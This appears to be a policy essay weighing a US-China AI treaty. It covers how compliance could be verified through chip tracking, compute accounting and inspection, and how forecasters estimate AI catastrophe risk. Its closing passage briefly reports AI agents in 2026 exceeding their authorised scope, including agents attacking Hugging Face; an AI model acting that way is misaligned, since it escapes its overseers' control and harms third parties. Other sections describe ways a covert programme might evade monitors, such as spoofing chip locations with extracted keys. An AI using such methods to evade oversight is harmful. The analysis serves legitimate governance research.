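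Including Versailles moves v from below the low-danger world's break-even point of 12% (which assumes that delay does no harm) to above it. In the high-danger world, where the break-even point is 56%, including it makes no difference. There are also good reasons to leave Versailles out. The victors imposed it on a defeated country, most of the rearmament happened after Hitler announced it in 1935, and the other powers could see the rearmament and did not stop it.

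Undiscovered cheating would raise v only a little. Suppose a great power had also secretly broken New START and nobody had noticed. Attempts would rise from three in six to four in six, and two of the four would have escaped detection. But neither would have been decisive, because a lasting advantage would surely have become visible by now. With Laplace's rule, v would rise from 6% to 8%. Hidden violations are evidence that states cheat more than the record shows, but also that many violations achieve little.

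### Whether the record applies to AI

In some respects, AI leaves fewer traces than a weapons programme. A government can copy a trained model in minutes. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". That makes AI more like a fermenter than a missile silo. If AI turned out to be as hard to inspect as biology, the Soviet biological weapons programme would be the most relevant precedent.

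Large data centres are more like missile silos because they are hard to hide, so War on the Rocks places AI between missiles and biotechnology. Dodge and Hochberg themselves name lithography machines, advanced packaging and electricity generation among the chokepoints through which the United States could slow China. Goods scarce enough to withhold from a rival should also be easier to count, though Dodge and Hochberg are right that controls on them are not self-enforcing.

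*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* explains that nuclear inspectors concentrate on the making of nuclear material, which needs large plants or produces detectable emissions, because the final assembly of a bomb can take place in a small laboratory. AI inspectors might concentrate on chips in the same way. The comparison would fail if better algorithms let a violator manage with few chips, whereas every bomb design so far has needed nuclear material.

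AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The same paper observes that nuclear detection has tended to improve in bursts after a failure. Inspectors gained broader powers after Iraq's programme was discovered, and governments learned to analyse trade data after the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan was exposed. An AI treaty might collapse after its first failure, before governments could apply the lessons. On the other hand, AI could help to analyse satellite images and trade records, and inspectors would have far fewer countries to watch closely than the IAEA does.

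The history of arms control is least useful for judging whether cheating on an AI agreement would be decisive. A state that caught the Soviet Union cheating still had its own nuclear weapons, so the Soviets could not use a modest advantage without risking retaliation. War on the Rocks warns that there may be no comparable restraint in an AI race whose winner gains a lasting monopoly. But AI might also improve gradually, in which case a rival could catch up after a breach, much as it could in the Cold War.

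These differences can raise or lower v. If an undetected AI breach had an 80% chance of being decisive instead of a one-in-three chance, v would rise from 6% to 13%. If two thirds of breaches also escaped detection instead of one third, v would be 27%. But if the AI Futures Project is right that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough, v would be below 5% even with the historical 50% rate of attempts.

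## Studies of how well AI limits could be verified

No inspector has ever checked compliance with an AI treaty, so the evidence about detection comes from research on how inspectors might do it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check on each other if either might use the full resources of the state to cheat. In their three example tasks, inspectors would have to find the other side's AI chips, show that those chips were not training a forbidden model, and confirm that a model offered for testing was the one in use.

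### Finding the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, gives two reasons, besides visibility, for starting with computing power. Governments can withhold chips, unlike ideas, and engineers can measure what a cluster can do.

The simplest method, which needs no new technology, is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply means that the chip is near the server that sent the signal. This would spare the host a visit, but each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

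Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together do the work of one large enough for satellites to spot easily.

Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring hardware. Aarne and Petrie propose exhaustively testing one in every thousand finished devices. If a government slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. By the same formula, the chance would be more than 99% for 5,000 doctored devices but only about 10% for 100. Sampling therefore works well against a secret training programme, which needs many chips, but poorly against the theft of a finished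 model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

### Showing what the chips did

A data centre could record the work of every chip to show that the hours missing from the record are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose such a run takes a million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it accounts for 99% of them, 72,000 are missing, and a cheat would need 14 months to accumulate enough for one run. A country with ten million chips that also accounts for 99% is missing 72 million chip-hours every month, enough for 72 forbidden runs. The records therefore have to become more complete as the stock of chips grows.

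Declarations also have to be true. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to detect undeclared work. The operator of a known cluster would have to produce tamper-proof evidence of how the cluster was used, and the other side would check that evidence against the declarations. The method would not show whether the declared work was legal, or find clusters that inspectors did not know about.

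Less detailed evidence would expose fewer secrets but be easier to fake. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from ordinary service if a state tried to disguise the training. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published through MIRI, totals such as the number of operations in a training run are not enough to rule out covert development. The paper instead proposes collecting evidence that identifies each piece of work.

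Another approach is to make chips unsuitable for forbidden work. Engineers could connect 128 chips closely to one another but allow very little data in or out of the group. The group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, because text contains little data. It could also train a small model, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips must exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

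A limit on capabilities would require testing the models. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed area that neither side can read, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these chips may not be secure enough against a state. Even if the chips were secure, researchers do not yet know how to test reliably for many of the properties that matter. Inspectors could therefore be certain they had the right model and still misjudge what it could do.

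### Several layers of checking

These technical checks would supplement older methods. Each government would declare its chips and data centres, inspectors would check the declarations, and intelligence agencies would use satellites, customs records and spies to look for anything undeclared. Insiders could also report a breach. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, because these methods have worked in other fields and can reveal almost any kind of violation. For example, a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which breached a treaty that had no inspectors. A Chinese or American engineer who reported a breach would take a great personal risk.

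Layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. If inspectors would find a certain kind of secret site 50% of the time, intelligence agencies 30% and whistleblowers 20%, and their chances were independent, the site would escape all three only 28% of the time. But if all three depended on the same tip, the second and third would add almost nothing. Layers also need to cover the same way of breaking the agreement to reinforce each other, so three ways of watching declared data centres do not make an undeclared one easier to find.

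*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint US-Chinese paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, divides verification methods into three complementary types: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It starts by turning broad goals, such as "AI must remain under human control", into claims that someone can check, such as "this site trained no model above the cap in March". It describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. The paper is evidence that researchers from the two countries can agree on what the problem is, but not that either government would admit the other's inspectors.

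*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, finds that verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons faces severe political obstacles. Trump and Xi have announced only one substantive understanding on AI, about human involvement in military decisions, and it falls largely in this area. A limit on training in data centres would be easier to verify, but the two governments have not discussed one publicly.

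### How far a hidden programme could get

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimates of what would escape detection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could find the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. The traced chips would then move to licensed sites that the other side could audit. The plan also estimates that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large sites that governments could declare, but this describes where the chips are, not how many inspectors could find. Neither figure is the chance of catching a cheat, who might use the untraced chips or misuse a declared site.

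Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to verification. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Recent experience with export controls is a reason to be cautious about the 98.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. If that estimate were right and China declared only 300,000, the United States could not tell from Epoch's range that more than half were missing, because 300,000 also falls within it. A treaty would give investigators much better access than Epoch had, since sellers would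 have to disclose their records and China would have agreed to cooperate. But it would also give China a reason to hide the chips from inspectors, whereas today smugglers mainly have to hide them from American customs.

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects assumes a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents when the plan came out, before allowing for the chance of later detection. In the version of the scenario where China cheats, the hidden programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Alexander's remaining 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of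 the supplement's range, and he reports that a programme of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors estimated that a hidden programme would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. They gave it about a 10% chance of secretly reaching AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040, and put the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50%.

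We can put those two numbers into the decision tree if we assume that every such secret success is decisive and that a weakened deal is as bad as a collapsed one. In the high-danger world, the expected loss is 22.5 under the agreement and 27.2 in the race. The risk of collapse adds about 11 units to the loss expected if the agreement were kept, and the risk of cheating adds about 3. Better inspection would remove only the cheating part. In the low-danger world, the expected loss is 7.5 under the agreement and 3.5 in the race, and cheating does more harm than collapse.

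The 10% figure comes from people who want the deal, and it depends on their scenario. They consider hidden programmes much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to automate its own research. They are confident that nobody would still be hiding a programme in 2040, partly because they expect inventions such as reliable lie detectors. A sceptic could reasonably double the figure, but even at 20% the agreement would have a lower expected loss than the race in the high-danger world (25.9).

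### How an alarm changes the probability of cheating

The value of monitoring depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and its monitors would raise an alarm in 70% of cases where the rival cheats and 5% of cases where it complies. Out of 1,000 cases, the rival cheats in 100, which produce 70 alarms, and complies in 900, which produce 45. Of the 115 alarms, 70 are genuine, so an alarm raises the probability of cheating to 61%. The monitors stay silent in the other 885 cases, and the rival is cheating in 30 of them, so silence lowers the probability to 3.4%.

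| Probability of cheating beforehand | Detection rate | False alarm rate | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 5% | 61% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 70% | 5% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 70% | 5% | 93% | 24% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 70% | 1% | 89% | 3.3% |

Two officials who initially put the chance of cheating at 1% and 50% can see the same alarm and disagree about whether it is real. They can also disagree when there is no alarm, since the more suspicious official still sees almost a one-in-four chance of cheating. The last two rows show that better detection mainly makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring, while fewer false alarms mainly make an alarm more credible.

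A second, independent alarm would raise the probability from 61% to 96%. Repeated years without an alarm are less informative than they look, because inspectors who missed a site last year will probably miss it again. False alarms also accumulate over time. If monitors reported once a year with a 5% false-alarm rate, a country that complied perfectly for ten years would still have a 40% chance of facing at least one accusation.

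### If a cheat needs fewer chips

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. If a hidden programme starts with a thirtieth of the computing power that the laboratories had before the deal, it could train what they could train then once algorithms became 30 times more efficient. That would take about five years if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, or about 15 if it halved every three years. Alexander accepts that a deal between rivals who do not trust each other becomes impossible once an academic computer can train a dangerous system. This is partly why Plan A is meant to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

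The plan tries to slow such progress by steering companies towards bigger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a hidden programme can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Yet it requires laboratories to publish their research, which would give the hidden programme every useful discovery. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic wanted legal restrictions on sharing new methods and security clearances for researchers. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe, though he was open to them if governments had the will. Another participant pointed out that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could then use it in secret.

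The problem is more serious if the important advances work on small machines. A participant who defended the plan estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so most of it would help a small programme little. According to another reply, people have long tried and failed to build more brain-like systems that learn from much less computation. This is a fair reason to consider a sudden breakthrough unlikely in any one year, but a treaty might have to last ten or fifteen years.

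### When better monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and exposure also applies to data centres. War on the Rocks examines an agreement under which each side would declare large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat would compare chip records with the declarations. To check that a run had stayed below the agreed threshold, monitors might want to know how the chips were connected and how heavily the laboratory used them. The same information could show them how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites served its security agencies.

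The usual way to limit what inspection reveals is to collect less data, for example only a signed statement that a chip stayed within the rules. The essay's main point is that better AI undermines this approach. A long series of harmless-looking statements may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, they could show when the next model is due. The inspected country must also consider what its rival might infer from today's data with future AI systems. Better analysis therefore raises both the chance of catching a cheat and the risk of agreeing to inspection, and opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

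Engineers could limit the leak by building monitors that physically cannot pass on more than the agreed answer, and by letting the inspected side see everything that leaves the building. Each side would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing every instruction through two security processors, one made by each bloc, which would shut the chip down if their results differed. A hidden flaw in one would then be harmless unless the other had the same flaw. They expect the duplication to be affordable if it raises the overhead from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. According to *War on the Rocks*, it is still a conjecture that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from secrets when a state is trying to defeat the monitors.

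### From an alarm to a decision

How a government should respond to an alarm depends on how dangerous the race would be. Suppose its only possible response is to restart the race, and an unanswered breach is always decisive. In the high-danger world, restarting has an expected loss of 30.2, while doing nothing after one alarm has an expected loss of 28.8, because there is still a 39% chance that the rival is innocent. The government should restart only if it is at least 65% sure of a breach, so one alarm is not enough but two independent ones are. In the low-danger world, it should restart if it is at least 12% sure. A government that fears the race more should therefore require more proof before it responds, which gives a violator extra time.

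That time could be very short. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under the plan, and a hundredfold again by 2040. If the deal then broke down, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be about 25 times faster in 2033 than before the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040. A process that would have taken a year before the deal might take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040, so monitors who needed several days to confirm a breach could be too late. A cheat might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. If this raised the resumed race's risk of catastrophe in the high-danger world from 20% to 30%, the agreement's expected loss in the earlier calculation would rise from 22.5 to 27.1, almost the same as the race's.

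Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's new data centres quickly, so American ones might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that leaders would order the destruction. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between an immediate economic disaster for both countries and a race in which it kept its own data centres. One suggestion is to let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would remove the delay, but 39% of alarms would lead to the destruction of a compliant country's data centres, given the error rates in the monitoring example.

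Freezing the number of chips while allowing slow progress in software would avoid most of this build-up. But the software could leak to hidden programmes, so this remedy for a late alarm worsens the problem of efficient algorithms.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras if the host lets them in. Most other methods need years of development. The estimates below all assume that someone funds this work and starts it in earnest.

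| Method | Readiness | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Available now | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| One design for a secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| Special hardware in data centres and a shared, mutually verified data centre | Possible "within a few years" | *Verification for International AI Governance*, July 2025 |
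| Plan A's monitoring equipment | One to two years | Astral Codex Ten, July 2026 |

These are forecasts by people who want the technology to exist, and Alexander had recently recommended grants for organisations working on it. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is at an earlier stage, because critics still need to find its flaws on paper before anyone attacks a working version in a laboratory. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still urging the American government to help set up hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a first fully verifiable data centre. On 28 July, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. Sacks's claim that compliance cannot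 be verified is therefore too strong for chip counts, but close to the truth for a complete system that could withstand a hostile state.

The timetable is tight if AI progresses as quickly as the treaty's advocates fear. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A two-year programme that began in January 2027 would finish just after that.

Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely on people instead of instruments. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. A reply in the discussion of the working paper suggests first verifying how models are used, and auditing finished models until inspectors can verify training. Both approaches would require a laboratory to show foreign inspectors more than the instruments would once they were ready, so the earliest agreements would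 be the most intrusive.

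## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Most published forecasts give a single overall probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, averaged over every future the forecaster considers possible, including some in which governments intervene. A government choosing between an agreement and a race needs a separate probability for each, because its decision depends largely on the difference between them. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%, the chance of an effective treaty at 20%, and the risk under that treaty at 2%. Her estimate of the risk without a treaty must then be 12%. Another forecaster could give the same overall probability but believe that a treaty would have no effect on the risk.

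A forecast can therefore be low even when the case for intervention is strong. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives asteroids as an example. If people were certain to divert any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but someone would still need to divert those asteroids.

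### The 2022 tournament and its sequel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. From June to October, the participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and could earn bonuses for persuading one another. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

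The table gives median forecasts for AI alone from the tournament, a smaller follow-up and the Institute's 2026 expert panel.

| Forecasters | Year | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2022 | Human extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.1% |
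| Concerned group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 10% |

None of these outcomes exactly matches the shared catastrophe in the decision tree. If people permanently lost control of AI but most of them survived, that would count as a catastrophe in the tree but might not in the forecasts. The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

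The sample and the wording of the questions may have affected the results. In the online discussion of the announcement, a commenter quoted the report as saying that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that when the researchers asked the public for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An Institute staff member replied that the size of this effect had surprised the team, but that the effect probably mattered less for experts, who had already thought about the question. Nobody in the discussion knew of a test on experts.

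In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, to find out why they disagreed. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, states that over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

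Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. They differed on how long AI would then take to surpass people by a wide margin, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

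The disagreement about society's response affects what the sceptics' 0.12% means for a treaty. A sceptic who expects governments to control dangerous AI in time has already assumed some of the policies that treaty advocates want, and could consistently think the risk would be much higher if governments did nothing.

### Fast and slow progress

The Institute launched a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government that relied only on the expert it trusted most would therefore still face a good deal of uncertainty.

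The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt.

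The benefit of a treaty depends on the chance of a decisive violation and other inputs, as well as on the eight-point gap for 2100. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% in a race or after a violation and 2% under a kept agreement, the break-even chance of a decisive violation is 44% with the high-danger world's other inputs and 21% with the low-danger world's.

But the experts were not asked what would happen if governments slowed AI on purpose. If progress were slow because advanced AI is hard to build, a secret project would also struggle, but under a treaty, anyone willing to break the rules might easily build the dangerous systems. If a treaty achieved only half of the eight-point reduction, the break-even points would fall to 36% and 9%.

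The panel's forecasts also reflect expected government action, though how much is unknown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

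The panel also made a forecast relevant to the claim that a race would damage democracy at home. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Like the forecasts of catastrophe, this one is conditional on the speed of AI progress, not on whether a treaty exists.

Lists of separate risks are harder to use because they do not show how much the risks overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an expert panel put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 AI risks. If each likelihood were exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent and 5% if they always occurred together.

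### How accurate the forecasters have been

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated progress in AI. On four tests of AI ability, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

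The 2026 panel put the risk at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% in the slower scenario, so forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may also underestimate the danger. If a forecaster accepts these figures and considers only these two scenarios, her overall risk is 4% when she gives rapid progress a 25% chance and 8% when she gives it a 75% chance. The forecasting errors are therefore a reason to raise low estimates somewhat, but they do not show by how much.

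The resolved questions also don't show whose estimates of long-term risk to believe. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them overall, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual participants were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The median forecasts were clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, which is some reason to prefer a panel's median to one member's estimate.

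### Estimates that depend on policy

A few people have estimated the risk under particular policies. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort. At the first and most coordinated level, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and slow, controlled progress. At the second, the American government secures one to three years for safety. At the third, a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on the problem, and at the fourth, a small team inside a company works on it with limited computing power. At the fifth, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the first level and 75% under the fifth.

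With those figures for a kept agreement and a race, and the high-danger world's other inputs, the agreement would have the lower expected loss unless the chance of a decisive violation exceeded 91%. But the 75% applies to a world that neglects safety almost completely. A race between countries might still include a careful company with a few months' lead, and the benefit of an agreement would then be smaller than the 68 points between Greenblatt's extremes. Countries willing to cooperate for ten years would probably also take AI's dangers more seriously in other ways, so the treaty itself might account for only part of the difference.

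Greenblatt nevertheless recommends that people focus on the two company-level plans. A plan can offer the lowest risk and still be a poor use of effort if governments are unlikely to adopt it.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows the AI Futures Project's Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If the 15% already includes the risk of the deal breaking down, adding a separate loss for collapse would count that risk twice.

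Kokotajlo compares his 15% estimate to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, also estimated the chance of doom at 15% but called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor use her remark to argue that people interpret the same number so differently that it may not even work as a warning.

These estimates address the right comparison, but each is one person's judgement. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo belong to the same small research community and have probably read many of the same arguments, so the similarity of their views is only weak evidence that they are right. Gan's simulations do not confirm their estimates, because he assumes how dangerous full-speed development is instead of estimating it.

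### Building an estimate from parts

Instead of asking for one number, an analyst can break a catastrophe into parts. A fault tree starts with the accident at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which any one would be enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a superintelligence that seizes control. Six conditions must all hold for catastrophe:

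- AI can in principle improve itself until it is superintelligent;
- people build an AI that does so;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the inputs were too uncertain. Their tree can still help identify which conditions a treaty would affect. A limit on training would mainly lower the chance of the second condition, and the time gained for research might lower the chance of the fourth. If, for illustration, each condition had a 90% chance given the others, the chance of catastrophe would be 53%. A treaty that halved the chance of the second condition would cut this to 27%.

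The tree covers only AI that improves itself, and it counts loss of control as a catastrophe only if the AI then causes great harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of risk and considers sudden and gradual loss of control separately. A fault tree would need a separate branch for gradual loss, joined to the first branch by an OR gate, so omitting it would make the total probability too low.

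In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a chain of six premises, assuming for each that the earlier ones were true. The table shows his original estimates, along with the results if each of the first five were ten percentage points lower or higher.

| Step, by 2070 | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
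| Developers can build very capable AI that plans strategically | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They have good reasons to use it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
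| All six | 1.8% | 5.1% | 12% |

Few people could justify choosing 40% over 30% or 50% for one of these steps, yet differences of that size across the steps change the result nearly sevenfold. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A treaty might make the second step less likely by making dangerous systems illegal and hard to hide. If it halved that step's probability to 40%, it would lower Carlsmith's original total by about 2.6 percentage points. The worked examples assign a larger loss, 3 units, to delay, so the treaty would also have to reduce the risk of rival dominance to be worthwhile. If the starting risk were 10%, the same treaty would lower it by 5 points.

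### How multiplication can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of Barrett and Baum's six conditions independently has a 90% chance in the hard case and a 10% chance in the easy case. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these six figures gives 1.6%. The correct figure is about 27%, because all six conditions hold about 53% of the time in the hard case and almost never in the easy case.

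Dividing a scenario into more steps can also lower the estimated probability of catastrophe without any new evidence. If an analyst is reluctant to call any step nearly certain and gives each one 90%, the same scenario has a 73% chance when divided into three steps and a 35% chance when divided into ten. An analyst can make the opposite error by adding more and more routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, which raises the estimate.

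A third difficulty is handling uncertainty about the inputs. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when the estimate for each step could be wrong by orders of magnitude. A few very dangerous possibilities can pull an average well above the typical value. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

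A decision based on expected loss has to account for the possibility that the risk is high. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 3.7%. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) is only 1%. It can be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions, but that is a different task from averaging over one's own uncertainty. In the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter objected to excessive confidence in the geometric mean, and a participant accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for ordinary averages.

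Analysts first used fault trees on a large scale in a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. The method works when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail, as they can for a reactor with known parts. Any such list for a general-purpose AI system is likely to be incomplete, because these systems work in open-ended settings and it is hard to see how they reach their decisions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts considered how to improve AI risk modeling.

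Bayesian networks, which record how the chance of each event depends on others, could prevent the error in the six-condition example. But experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them, and large networks are difficult to compute. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what would qualify, and they propose no complete model themselves. A government therefore has no accepted method for calculating the risk of a race or of an agreement.

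### AI agents that exceeded their authority

Analysts can revise their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe after an incident. In 2026, AI agents several times acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, and in one incident OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute's panel finished answering its questions before this attack, so its forecasts do not take it into account.

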